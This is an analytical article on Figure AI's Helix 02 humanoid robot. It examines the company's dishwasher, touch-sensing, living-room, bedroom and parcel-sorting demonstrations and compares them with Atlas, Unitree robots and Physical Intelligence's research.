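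Breakable dishes also make recovery harder. The robot can pick up a plastic cup that falls into the rack and carry on, but if a wine glass breaks there, somebody has to clear up the pieces. The robot in the earlier example slips on 5% of its actions, recovers from 80% of those slips and finishes 54% of its runs. If half of the slips it could recover from with plastic would break a glass, it recovers from only 40%. The reliability of each action then drops to 97%, and the robot finishes about 16% of its runs, even though it slips no more often than before.

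Adcock's video shows that the robot could handle glass, which reasonably answered the suggestion that it couldn't. It doesn't show how often the robot would drop or break something over a whole load of dishes. To measure that, Figure would have to repeat the four-minute run with glass and china and publish the number of breakages.

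## Short films of touch and hand cameras

Alongside the dishwasher film, Figure released four short films of finer work. The robot unscrews a bottle cap, picks one pill out of an organiser, pushes 5 ml from a syringe and takes metal parts out of a cluttered box. Figure says these were its first demonstrations of neural networks that depend on Figure 03's palm cameras and fingertip sensors.

Figure gave no success rates or numbers of attempts for these films, as with the dishwasher film. It also published no runs without touch or palm cameras, so viewers can't tell how much either sense contributed. Other groups have made that comparison on their own robots, and most found large gains.

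### When the hand hides the object

When a robot views its work through a camera in its head, its hand gets in the way. Suppose the camera is 60 cm from a pill organiser. A fingertip 2 cm wide, held 3 cm above the pill, hides a strip about 2.1 cm wide at the bottom of the compartment. That can be the whole compartment, so the pill is hidden when the robot most needs to locate it.

A palm camera can show the fingertips and the pill in the same image, and from 10 cm away the pill looks six times as wide as it does from 60 cm through the same lens. Without that view, the robot could remember the pill's position and calculate the fingertip's position from its joint readings, but small errors add up along the arm. If the shoulder reading is off by 0.2 degrees, a hand 60 cm away is off by 2 mm.

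Figure gave the palm cameras a wide field of view and a short delay. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark that includes a model of a humanoid robot, gives an idea of how much such cameras help. One policy succeeded in 47.1% of attempts on average with head and wrist cameras, and in 27.5% when retrained with only the head camera.

Fingers that close around an object can block a palm camera's view, and an object pressed against the palm covers the lens. *FingerViP* (2026) describes a robot hand that has cameras in its fingertips instead, partly because wrist cameras often failed to show enough detail just before contact.

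### What the fingertip sensors measure

No camera directly shows how hard a finger is pressing. An object held between two fingertips stays in place as long as, at each fingertip,

sideways force ≤ μ × squeezing force

where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 300 g glass weighs about 3 newtons, so each fingertip carries 1.5. If μ is 0.5, each has to squeeze with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is greasy and μ is only 0.25, each needs 6. The two glasses may look identical until one starts to slide.

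Figure's three grams correspond to a force of 0.03 newtons. The company says this sensitivity lets Helix distinguish a secure grip from one that is about to slip. Under the rule above, this would require measuring sideways force as well as pressure. The sensor might also pick up the small changes in pressure that come before a slip. Figure has not said which forces its sensor measures, whether it can locate a contact on the fingertip, or how large a force it can handle. The three grams are also the company's own number, and when Figure 03 came out, The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* noted that there were no independent benchmarks.

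Figure developed its own sensor after concluding that existing ones would not survive real-world use. It also made the fingertips softer, which spreads contact over a larger area and steadies the grip even without sensing. Before that, Helix had a cruder substitute for touch. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, which covers parcel sorting, describes adding force readings to the policy's input as a "sense of touch proxy".

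### The bottle cap

One hand has to hold the bottle still while the other turns the cap. Suppose the cap has a radius of 1.4 cm and takes 0.3 newton metres to turn, and μ is 0.6. Two fingertips on opposite sides must each squeeze with

0.3 / (2 × 0.6 × 0.014) ≈ 18 newtons

The hand on the bottle needs less than half of those 18 newtons if the bottle's radius is 3.3 cm, and squeezing much harder could crush thin plastic. A camera can show that the fingers have slid around the cap or that the bottle has buckled, but only after it has happened. Touch readings could let the policy adjust earlier. Eighteen newtons is about 600 times the three-gram threshold, though, so for this task the sensors' accuracy at large forces matters more than their sensitivity to small ones.

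Touch can also help a robot decide how far to turn an object. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four policies to open a door whose knob had to turn 60 degrees, then tested them on identical-looking doors that needed 72 or 80. One policy with touch turned the knob further and opened the 72-degree door in 80% of attempts and the 80-degree door in 53%. The other three, including a second policy with touch, kept turning the knob by about the same amount. Their success rates fell by about half at 72 degrees and almost to zero at 80. Bottle caps also differ in how far they must turn, but Figure shows only one film and does not say how many kinds of bottle the robot can open.

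### The pill

Figure says the pill is often out of the head camera's view, so the palm camera has to find it. The fingertip sensors can then detect the fingers pressing against the pill, but not its weight, because a typical half-gram pill weighs only a sixth of the smallest weight they can detect. The policy still has to combine touch with finger positions, since two fingertips pressing against each other also produce a signal. If the fingertips stop 7 mm apart, there is probably a pill between them.

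The closest published task is in *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a robot with similar hardware. It had two five-fingered hands with touch sensors in every fingertip, plus cameras on the head and wrists. The robot had to unlock a compartment in a small box, flip up the lid, pick up a little ball, put it in and press the lid shut. Over 16 trials it earned 41% of the available points, or about two of the five steps per trial. Taking a pill out of an open organiser may be easier than this.

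### Five millilitres from a syringe

Figure says the robot pushes "exactly 5 ml" from the syringe. In a syringe with an inner diameter of 14.5 mm, the robot must move the plunger 3 cm, and each millimetre of error changes the dose by about 0.17 ml, or 3%. The rubber seal makes this harder because it tends to stick and then jump forward. A camera may show the jump only after it has happened. Fingertip sensors can detect the force building up and then dropping, which gives the policy a chance to reduce its push.

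But the robot has to judge volume from the position of its thumb or an image of the scale, because touch doesn't measure it. Figure reports no measured volume and doesn't say in its written account how full the syringe was at the start. If the syringe contained only 5 ml, the robot could have pushed until the plunger stopped.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DexTac*, tested that simpler version in the same month that Figure released its film. A robot hand had to pick up a syringe and press the plunger all the way down with its thumb. The researchers taught it by moving its fingers by hand, with 30 demonstrations for each of three syringe sizes, and then ran 60 trials of each policy:

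| Policy | Plunger fully pressed |
|---|---|
| Camera and joint readings only | 0 of 60 |
| Touch, with corrections for force | 36 of 60 |
| Touch, with corrections for force and contact location | 55 of 60 |

Without touch, the thumb usually pushed too weakly or the other fingers lost their grip. With force corrections alone, the hand pushed hard enough, but the thumb often slid off the plunger. This was worst on the smallest syringe, where correcting the contact location raised successes from 4 of 20 to 17 of 20. A sensor that measures only how hard a finger presses would not detect this problem, so it matters whether Figure's sensor can locate a contact.

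The jump from 0 to 36 overstates what the sensor readings alone contribute, because the policy without touch also ran without the force corrections. In a further test, the camera helped mainly with picking up the syringe. When the hand was already holding the syringe, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with the camera and 17 without it. When it had to pick the syringe up first, removing the camera cut its successes from 17 to 10.

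### Metal parts from a cluttered box

The metal parts came from Figure's own factory. They overlap, hide one another and move when the robot touches them, so a grasp that looked good in the last image may no longer work. Figure says the robot chooses a grasp by sight and confirms by touch that the grip is secure.

A robot with a secure grip could still be holding two parts instead of one. Xiang and colleagues had a robot take a single utensil from a crowded bin using a wrist camera and no touch. The better of two policies succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts, and the policies tended to grab several chopsticks at once. Touch could help if the sensors measure sideways force. An extra 20 g part would add 0.2 newtons of weight, well above Figure's threshold, but that weight would pull along the fingertips instead of pressing into them.

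The researchers could not test touch sensing on this task because their sensors were too bulky for the bin. Figure builds its sensors into the fingertips, which is a practical advantage. But like the study's sensors, they don't cover the backs of the fingers, which can also hit things when a hand pushes into a pile. In nearly half of the better policy's attempts at the utensil task, the force at the wrist exceeded 40 newtons.

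### How much the extra senses help

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, tested hand cameras and touch separately and together on a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper at the Toyota Research Institute. Every policy had a scene camera and a first-person camera. For each combination of hand cameras and touch, the researchers trained a new policy on the same demonstrations and gave it 60 trials per task.

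| Successes out of 60 | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Insert a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

The bag is a good stand-in for Figure's organiser and parts box, since the outside cameras can't see the marker. Adding either touch or the camera more than doubled the number of successes, and touch helped more. Once the robot had touch, adding the camera made no consistent difference. If the same is true of Figure 03, one of its two new senses may account for most of its success in some of the films.

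Touch helped much less with objects in plain view. The robot put a rigid block in a box in 15 of 25 trials both with and without touch. Yang and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

Niu and colleagues' robot is more like Figure's. On six tasks, including turning a page, opening a padlock and screwing in a light bulb, it averaged 65% with touch and 42% without, again with 16 trials per task and partial credit. Part of the gain came from using touch quickly. The robot plans 16 small movements at a time and revises them with fresh touch readings every four movements. Without this arrangement, the average fell to 60%. Helix 02's S1 sends targets 200 times a second, but Figure hasn't said how often new touch readings influence them.

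Touch can also make a policy worse. When Niu and colleagues added force readings to π0.5, which had learned without touch, its average over twelve tasks dropped from 17% to 6%. Xiang and colleagues compared π0.5 with a related model that its developers had designed and trained for touch. On four tasks with 30 attempts each, π0.5 succeeded 67 times in total and the touch model 50 times. Most of the gap came from tightening a screw with an Allen key, where π0.5 succeeded 17 times and the touch model 3 times. The key often slipped a little in the gripper, and the touch model tended to stop as if the screw were already tight. On the original doorknob task, forces exceeded 40 newtons in 43% of the touch model's attempts, compared with 7% for π0.5.

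The benefit of touch therefore depends heavily on how a policy learns to use the signal, and Figure has disclosed only that touch is one of S1's inputs. Figure could test how much touch contributes by disconnecting the sensors, but that can exaggerate their value. *FELT* (2026) reports a tube-insertion task in which a policy with touch succeeded in 55% of 20 trials. Its success rate fell to 20% when researchers replaced its touch readings with zeros, but a policy trained on vision alone reached 40%. More than half of the apparent loss came from giving the first policy readings it had not learned to handle. A fairer test of Figure's sensors would compare Helix 02 with a version trained without them.

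## How outside observers judged it, and the contrast with acrobatic robots

Journalists received Helix 02 warmly in early 2026, and most kept close to Figure's announcement in their reports. Their coverage did not establish how the robot compared with humanoids that could already dance and do backflips, or how close it was to cleaning an ordinary kitchen. Engineers have described how several of the acrobatic robots work, so a fair comparison is possible. Epoch AI examined the kitchen question two weeks after the film came out.

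### Press coverage

In Futurism, a technology news site, Tangermann welcomed the film as a change from videos of humanoids doing backflips, throwing punches and, in one case, kicking their maker's chief executive in the chest. Tangermann found those stunts impressive but "not hugely practical", and also advised readers to view such demonstrations with some skepticism, since companies film them in controlled settings and a real kitchen may be far messier.

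The Decoder went through the technical claims and wrote that, if the robot really worked without human help, the film was a notable improvement over earlier demonstrations. Ngo stayed closer to the announcement, as did eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, which called the model "a significant step toward practical robot autonomy".

*Video Friday* (2026), the weekly selection of robot videos in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, featured Helix 02 three days after its release. The same column showed a Westwood Robotics humanoid picking up a can while walking. The columnist remarked on not having seen much of that, which suggests that handling objects while walking was still unusual.

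The best-known sceptic in the press at the time was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reported that Brooks considered Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks had argued this in an essay four months before the Helix 02 film, so he was judging humanoids in general.

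Harvey (2025) had already written in *The Robot Olympics Are Here* that online audiences tend to respond to a flashy robot by telling it to wash the dishes, then complain about how it washes them when it tries. The argument over Figure's plastic tableware fits this pattern, although the complaint was reasonable.

### Figure's argument about jumping and dancing robots

In its announcement, Figure contrasted Helix 02 with humanoids that jump, dance or do yoga. It wrote that nearly all of these robots are "not truly steerable", because most replay motions planned offline, with little feedback. According to Figure, "behavior collapses" if an object shifts or a contact happens differently than planned.

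The Decoder repeated this argument without testing it. The argument combines claims about where a movement comes from, how much the robot senses while performing it, and what happens when something changes. A robot can follow a fixed dance and still react to a shove, so each claim needs checking separately.

### Atlas: a fixed movement with constant correction

Boston Dynamics makes Atlas, probably the best-known acrobatic humanoid. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company and its research partner, the RAI Institute, have controlled it.

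For Atlas's earlier parkour and dance routines, animators designed the movement in advance. During the performance, one program continually planned the next moment of motion to stay close to the animation, and another turned that plan into joint commands. This is close to what Figure describes, although the robot constantly corrected itself. Sleiman and colleagues acknowledge that such controllers depend on an accurate model of the surroundings and are hard to use when contacts are complex or uncertain.

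The current Atlas is electric, stands about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kg. It learns by motion tracking, the method Figure used for S0. RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) reports that each manoeuvre took about 150 million simulator runs. The reference movements come from animation and from people in motion-capture suits, including a Boston Dynamics employee for some football kicks.

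In Sleiman and colleagues' system, the policy receives the next pose in the reference, the robot's current joint and body readings, and its own previous output. It then adjusts the reference:

commanded angle = reference angle + correction

If the recording shows a 40-degree knee bend but the robot is tipping forwards, the policy might command 46 degrees instead. Atlas used this method to cartwheel, crawl on its stomach and perform a short breakdance. The researchers trained a separate policy for each movement, which took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. They also trained one policy on many movements, but used it only in simulation.

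Atlas therefore gets plenty of feedback about its own body but none about the room. It can't even reliably measure which way it is facing, because its motion sensor drifts. A heading error of 5 degrees puts a robot 26 cm off course after three metres. That hardly matters in a breakdance, but it would prevent the robot from putting a plate in a rack.

The same method taught a Unitree G1 to climb onto a box by copying a person in a video. Figure's criticism is accurate here, because the policy received no images and the box had to be roughly where the reference movement required. If somebody had moved it half a metre to the side, the robot would have tried to climb where there was no box.

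But "behavior collapses" is too sweeping a description of movements planned in advance, because reinforcement learning can teach a robot when to depart from its plan. Sleiman and colleagues mention an earlier system that learned from a single planned demonstration to pass through spring-loaded doors and handle heavy dishwashers. Its policy coped with differences between objects and recovered in ways that weren't in the demonstration.

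### Unitree: fixed choreography with position sensing

On 16 February 2026, less than three weeks after the Helix 02 film, 24 of Unitree's G1 robots performed kung fu at the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show. They sparred with human performers, vaulted over tables, did backflips and ran at up to 4 metres a second. At the previous year's gala, 16 Unitree robots had twirled handkerchiefs and walked slowly between formations.

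People planned the routine in advance. In an interview published by Cheng as *After this year’s gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said preparations began in November. The team and the show's directors chose dozens of martial arts moves, then spent much of their time fitting them to the music and the human performers. Even a fall during the drunken boxing was scripted. According to CGTN (2026), the robots kept time to within a tenth of a second.

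Unitree's press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) calls the performance "fully autonomous", evidently meaning that no operator steered the robots, since people had chosen every move. Figure also calls its dishwasher run autonomous, but in that run the robot had to work out how to grasp each dish.

The Unitree robots did sense their surroundings, however. Each combined its joint and body readings with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to work out its position hundreds of times a second. Unitree had further trained general motion controllers so that the robots could correct their positions mid-routine. Without these corrections, small errors would have built up from one move to the next. At 4 metres a second, a robot that is a tenth of a second late is 40 cm out of place, which is dangerous on a stage shared with children.

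So Figure's description is right about Unitree's choreography but wrong about the feedback. Wang also says the robots can run along arbitrary paths, which is steering in the ordinary sense. CGTN goes further, saying that they judged their distance from the tables and adjusted their steps to clear them. CGTN belongs to the state broadcaster that produced the gala, and neither it nor Unitree explains what would have happened if someone had moved a table.

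### Acrobatics that a robot can steer

A research system from the same month comes much closer to refuting Figure. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Liu, 2026) describes a G1 that crosses obstacle courses using its own depth sensor, which measures the distance to objects.

The method starts from short recordings of human skills, such as a vault or a climb, and joins them into long sequences by motion matching. This technique describes each recorded frame with a list of numbers f, which might include the pose and the direction of travel. To continue a sequence, it looks for the frame i that minimises

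|fᵢ − f|²

where f without the subscript describes the current situation. The closest match gives the smoothest transition from one skill to the next.

On the course, the robot receives only depth readings and a simple command for speed and direction. It uses these to choose whether to step over, climb onto, vault or roll off each obstacle. It climbed obstacles up to 1.25 metres high, 96% of its own height, and adapted when obstacles changed during a run.

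Figure wrote "nearly all", so one exception doesn't contradict its claim, and Liu's work came out after the announcement. But that work shows that steering and acrobatics are compatible and that motion tracking isn't the obstacle.

### How Helix 02 differs

S0 and Atlas's policies have much the same job:

joint command = tracker(target pose, body readings)

The main difference is that Atlas's breakdance takes its target poses from a file, while in Helix 02, S1 generates them from live sensor readings. If an engineer replaced S1 with a recording of a dance, S0 would presumably perform it, because S0 learned by following recordings.

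| Robot | Source of the target movement | Sensing of the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, cartwheel and breakdance | Recording or animation, fixed in advance | None |
| Unitree G1, 2026 gala | Choreography fixed in advance, with position corrections | Lidar |
| Unitree G1, Liu's parkour | Skill chosen during the run | Depth sensor |
| Figure 03, dishwasher | S1, during the run | Cameras and touch |

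S0 also has to follow whatever movements S1 commands, while each of Atlas's policies has to perform only one movement. But S0's movements are much gentler than Atlas's.

The dishwasher film is good evidence that cameras guided the robot. If the robot turned one degree too far and then walked three metres, it would arrive about 5 cm to the side of its target, and the racks allow an error of only about a centimetre. A robot replaying recorded movements would be very unlikely to cross the kitchen several times and still place the dishes.

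A better test of steering would have been to move a cup while the robot was reaching for it, or to change the instruction halfway through. Figure's announcement describes neither. Nine months earlier, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops control models for robots made by others, had published *π0.5* (2025), which includes footage of people interfering with a robot's work.

Figure was also not the first to get a humanoid to walk and handle objects under a learned policy. In August 2025, Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas performing a long, continuous sequence of tasks that combined walking with object handling. According to The Robot Report, Boston Dynamics collects demonstrations by teleoperation, on the real robot and in simulation, and trains one neural network on all the tasks.

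This weakens Figure's claim to be the first to demonstrate "such long horizon" control of a humanoid's whole body from camera images. The claim might still hold if it depends on how long the run lasted or exactly how the network controls the legs. But the Atlas video shows that a company known for robots that do backflips was working on the same problem, with similar methods, five months before Helix 02.

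### What acrobatics shows about a robot

Acrobatics severely tests a robot's motors, gears and joints. In part of the gala, launchers threw Unitree's robots two to three metres into the air, and the robots had to land by themselves. Because the launchers supplied the height, the stunt doesn't show how strong the robots' legs are. A robot whose body drops two metres hits the ground at 6.3 metres a second, a more violent impact than most household accidents would cause, apart from a fall down the stairs.

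Developing such stunts also reveals weak points. Notebookcheck's *Boston Dynamics’ new Atlas humanoid robot pulls off backflip with cartwheel* reports that Atlas lost a hand on its first backflip attempt. Boston Dynamics included falls in the video it released in February 2026, while Figure showed none for the dishwasher task.

A group performance can even be modest evidence of reliability. If each of 24 robots had a 1% chance of going wrong during a show, all of them would get through it only 79% of the time. But the routine took three months to prepare, and a robot can't rehearse that way for work in a kitchen.

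Wang argues that a robot needs to move well before it can do useful work. This is sound, because a robot that falls over can't carry plates. CGTN reports the further argument that robots stable enough for kung fu should be even more stable in practical jobs. This is true of balance, but stability doesn't help a robot find a glass, grip it without breaking it or decide where to put it.

In the same interview, Wang says that robots work well when engineers program them for a particular place, but that every home is different and robot intelligence isn't general enough yet. Physical Intelligence similarly says that the biggest challenge in robotics is coping with new settings and objects, rather than agility. The same doubt applies to Helix 02, because Figure's announcement showed the dishwasher task in only one kitchen. The robot takes its targets from cameras, so it can respond to a cup that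 has moved, but this doesn't guarantee that it can work in a different kitchen.

### Epoch AI's grades

Rivière and Denain (2026) published the most systematic outside assessment, *Where Autonomy Works*, for the research group Epoch AI on 10 February 2026. They graded the state of robotics on 14 tasks, basing each grade on the best-performing robot, humanoid or not. They reviewed films, papers and company statements but did not test any robots.

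They used five grades:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints, and are not close to working in the real world.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
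- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value.

None of the six household tasks reached either of the deployment grades.

| Household task | Grade |
|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab |
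| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab |

Rivière and Denain's kitchen grade applies to robots in general, not to Helix 02 specifically. They defined the task as loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and removing visible debris from the cooking surfaces. No robot had done all three. They called Figure's dishwasher demonstration the most complete of any company's, and judged that loading a dishwasher and cleaning a countertop were each approaching "validated in lab".

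Even that may be generous to Figure, because the higher grade requires reasonable reliability and Figure had published no success rate for the task. Parcel sorting did earn the higher grade, largely because an hour of uncut video showed a Figure robot handling over 95% of the packages correctly.

### Which films the remarks refer to

Rivière and Denain discuss Figure's robots under several tasks without naming the films. The details they mention identify some of them.

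| Remark | Most likely film | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot unloads the dishwasher, uses cabinets and starts a wash | Helix 02, January 2026 | The September 2025 film showed only loading, and TIME reported that October that a person had to start the wash |
| It adds detergent and takes dishes from a sink | Uncertain | Figure's announcement of Helix 02 mentions neither |
| It is about 40% slower than a person and doesn't handle small cutlery | Probably Helix 02, January 2026 | The remarks follow the description of the full dishwasher task |
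| It tidies a sofa area | An earlier Figure 03 film | Figure released its Helix 02 living-room film in March, after the assessment |
| It sorts parcels and folds towels | First Helix, 2025 | Figure already listed both as existing abilities in September 2025 |

The sink could come from Figure's October 2025 compilation, in which the robot rinsed dishes. Rivière and Denain may therefore have combined several films into one description. Doing so is reasonable for grading a task, but it makes the robot seem more capable than it was in any single film.

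If the speed estimate refers to the January film, and "40% slower" means working at 60% of human speed, a person would need about 2 minutes 24 seconds for the robot's four-minute job. Sixty percent of human speed is fast for a household robot. Rivière and Denain put the other robots they mention for dishwasher loading and cutlery, from SkildAI and Sunday, at no more than a quarter of human speed.

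They give speed little weight in the home, though, because the owner can do something else while the robot works. Leaving out forks and knives is a more serious limitation. Cutlery is thin and often lies in tangled piles, and almost every load includes it, so an owner would have to finish the job by hand.

Rivière and Denain also note that Figure hadn't shown its robot in a new kitchen. They suggest that a connection to OpenAI's models, which helps the robots track their progress through a task, might make working in one easier. Figure's announcement doesn't mention such a connection. If an outside model monitored progress during the January run, that would help explain how the robot kept track of which dishes it had already handled.

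### Comparison with Physical Intelligence

Rivière and Denain compared Figure's dishwasher work with Physical Intelligence's cleaning. Robots running Physical Intelligence's models had moved dirty dishes to the sink, wiped surfaces, put items away in cabinets and drawers, and scrubbed a greasy pan. They had done some of this in homes that were not in the training data, though the company didn't claim that for scrubbing the pan.

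The evidence for unfamiliar homes comes mainly from π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. In tests of whole cleaning jobs, such as putting dishes in the sink, the model completed 83% of the steps. On the simpler job of putting unfamiliar kinds of objects in a drawer, it succeeded 94% of the time. That success rate fell to 31% when the model was trained without data from robots in many other homes.

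Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes in the training data. When trained on data from about 100 homes, the model did almost as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home. Figure's account of Helix 02 lacks this comparison, which measures how much worse a robot performs somewhere unfamiliar.

Physical Intelligence's robots had clear weaknesses too. They rolled on wheels, so they never had to balance. They often failed on the first try, and the company called π0.5 "far from perfect". The pan came from a later set of challenges, the "Robot Olympics" of December 2025, in which the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. Even so, Benjie Holson, the roboticist who had proposed the challenges, told Scientific American that robots had managed almost all of them within three months. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers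 could do using only vision.

Figure and Physical Intelligence had made progress on different parts of the problem. Figure's robot walked on legs and used five-fingered hands to do one long job at a good speed, in a kitchen it had probably trained in. Physical Intelligence's robots did shorter and simpler jobs, often slowly, in places they had never been.

By Rivière and Denain's criteria, Physical Intelligence was closer to what a household needs. They consider adapting to new places the main obstacle to useful robots, and advise readers not to assume a robot can adapt this way unless a company has shown it. They add that new rooms may not be the hardest part. Neither company had tested how its robots handle dried-on food, unfamiliar dishes or a nearly full dishwasher.

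## Later household films and long continuous runs

Figure released two more household films of Helix 02 after the dishwasher run, one set in a living room in March 2026 and one in a bedroom in May. Both showed new skills, but Figure gave no success rate with either. In May, Figure also streamed its robots sorting parcels for days, long enough for viewers to see them make mistakes.

### Tidying a living room

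In the March film, the robot wets a dirty surface with a spray bottle, wipes it with a towel, collects toys and tidies the couch. It also picks up a remote control, turns it around in its hand and presses a button to switch off the television.

Much of the difficulty comes from having only two hands. The robot tucks the toy bin under one arm so that it can pick things up with both hands. When it doesn't need the towel, it throws the towel over its shoulder or holds it under an arm. A towel on the shoulder is probably out of the head camera's view, so the latest image alone wouldn't show it. Figure explained in 2025 that the parcel-sorting version of the first Helix had a short visual memory that combined several recent video frames. A similar memory would help here, but Figure hasn't said whether Helix 02 has one.

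The robot also tosses a pillow onto the couch. It can correct a grasp halfway through, but it can't correct a throw after letting go. Ignoring air resistance and differences in height, a pillow thrown upwards at 45 degrees with speed v travels

distance = v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10% error in speed changes the distance by about 20%, or 30 cm on a throw of 1.5 metres. A couch is a large enough target to allow for that.

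At one point the robot sidesteps through the narrow gap between the coffee table and the couch while handling objects, which requires careful foot placement. The hip and foot movements in the dishwasher film are better evidence that Helix 02 controls the leg joints directly, because a conventional walking controller that accepts sideways speed commands can also sidestep.

### Was the robot remotely operated?

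Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, responded to the living-room film by asking, "Autonomously or remotely operated?" Adcock replied, "Fully autonomous." Benzinga's *Nvidia-Backed Figure Shows Humanoid Robot* (2026), which reported the exchange, said critics had raised the same question about Optimus. In a December 2025 video, an Optimus appeared to take off a headset before falling over.

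Adcock's answer is clear but adds no evidence. Visitors could test the claim by moving the toys and disconnecting the robot from its network before it starts, but Figure's announcement doesn't describe such a test.

The answer also covers only the filmed run. Figure may well have used teleoperation to record the training demonstrations, and a robot trained that way could still do the job by itself.

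### Two robots and one bed

In the May film, two robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. They open doors, hang up a garment, put headphones on a stand, close a book, push in a chair and make the bed. One robot balances on one leg while pressing a bin pedal with its other foot. Nvidia's SONIC had already learned to open a bin this way, and Figure's single film doesn't show whether its robot is more reliable at it.

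According to Figure, both robots run the same policy, with no messages between them, no shared planner and no central coordinator. Each one watches the other through its own cameras. With π for the policy, the arrangement is

action of robot A = π(what A senses, A's instruction)

action of robot B = π(what B senses, B's instruction)

The robots stand on opposite sides of the bed, so the same policy receives different images and produces different actions for each. When B lifts its edge of the comforter, A's cameras show B's arms moving and the fabric rising. The policy treats these movements as part of the scene, as it would a door swinging open. If the training recordings contain many moments in which a partner lifted and the demonstrator responded by lifting too, the policy learns to do the same.

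Figure used this approach for a simpler task in 2025. It added a few parcel-sorting demonstrations in which a person held out a hand, and the robot learned to give that person the package instead of putting it on the conveyor. Figure describes the bedroom robots as inferring each other's intent, but learned reactions to visible movement might be enough to explain their behavior.

Two robots running identical policies can get in each other's way when they are in equivalent positions. If a pillow lies exactly between them, both might reach for it. If each then backs away from the other's arm, neither picks it up. Bed-making mostly avoids this problem because the robots need to do the same thing on opposite sides.

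It isn't clear how the other chores were divided, such as which robot takes the headphones and which takes the rubbish. Each robot might do whatever is nearest, or Figure might have given them different instructions. In the second case, a person would have divided the work, even though the robots exchanged no messages. Figure hasn't published the instructions.

Figure emphasises that a comforter is difficult to handle because it has no fixed shape and each robot's pull changes the other's task. But soft fabric also tolerates poor timing. If one robot reacts a fifth of a second late while the other moves its hands at half a metre a second, their hands end up 10 cm out of step. The slack in a loose comforter absorbs that error, but if the robots were carrying a table, the same delay could knock one of them off balance.

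Figure believes this was the first time a single learned network had controlled several humanoids as they walked and handled objects together. Its February 2025 grocery film had already shown two robots using the same set of parameters, but without walking. Figure reports no trial in which one robot was stopped halfway through or replaced with a person, which would be a harder test of how well the other adapts.

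### "Just by adding new data"

Figure says Helix 02 learned the skills in both films "just by adding new data", with no new algorithms. If that is right, the same design and training procedure worked for very different objects, and engineers didn't have to write separate programs for towels and bedding. That would be good evidence that the method is general.

The films don't establish that the trained robot is general. A general robot would manage a new chore with no new data, or at least need less data for each chore than for the last. Figure hasn't said how much data the living room or the bedroom required, so outsiders can't tell whether the bedroom was easier to teach. They also can't tell whether the robot that makes the bed can still load the dishwasher, since Figure may have trained separate parameters for each film.

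Figure's parcel work gives a rough idea of how much recording a home might require. In 2025, the company used about 60 hours of demonstrations to reach 94% accuracy on that one job. If a home has 50 chores and each needs 60 hours, one operator working 40 hours a week would take 75 weeks to record them all. The real total could be much lower because chores share many movements, but repeating even a small part of this work in every customer's home would be expensive.

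Neither film shows how the robots would perform in a home they hadn't trained in. Figure later tested a newer version, Helix 2.5, in 30 unfamiliar homes and reported success in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

### Sorting parcels for days

A short film can easily miss a fault that would bother an owner every day. Suppose a robot gets stuck once an hour on average, at random times. The chance that it gets through t hours without getting stuck is

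e^(−t)

For a two-minute film, the chance is 97%. For an eight-hour shift, it is 0.03%.

On 13 May 2026, Figure began streaming an eight-hour shift from its headquarters in San Jose. A Figure 03 running Helix 02 stood at a conveyor, looked for the barcode on each package, picked the package up and put it on the belt with the barcode facing down. Two more robots waited on chargers behind it. Figure continued the stream after the eight hours ended.

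The run reportedly lasted about 200 hours, but the first 50 are the best documented. *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* (Ticong, 2026) gave the count on the second day. On the third day, Adcock said the robots had handled close to 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026).

The two counts average 2.8 and 3.0 seconds per package, close to the three seconds that Adcock describes as human speed. Since these averages include robot changes and pauses, the conveyor can't have stood idle for long. At three seconds per package, 200 hours would mean about 240,000 packages.

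Adcock said that nobody had intervened during the 50 hours. On the second day, he also claimed "zero failures", according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, citing Business Insider. He probably meant that no problem had stopped the run, because individual sorting errors were easy to see. Adcock said that a robot that gets stuck resets itself, and one with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes over. Figure hasn't published the number of resets or maintenance breaks.

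Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, noticed some packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot knocked off the conveyor. In a post to a robotics mailing list titled *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, Alan described the robot as almost perfect with soft packages but saw many boxes with the label facing sideways.

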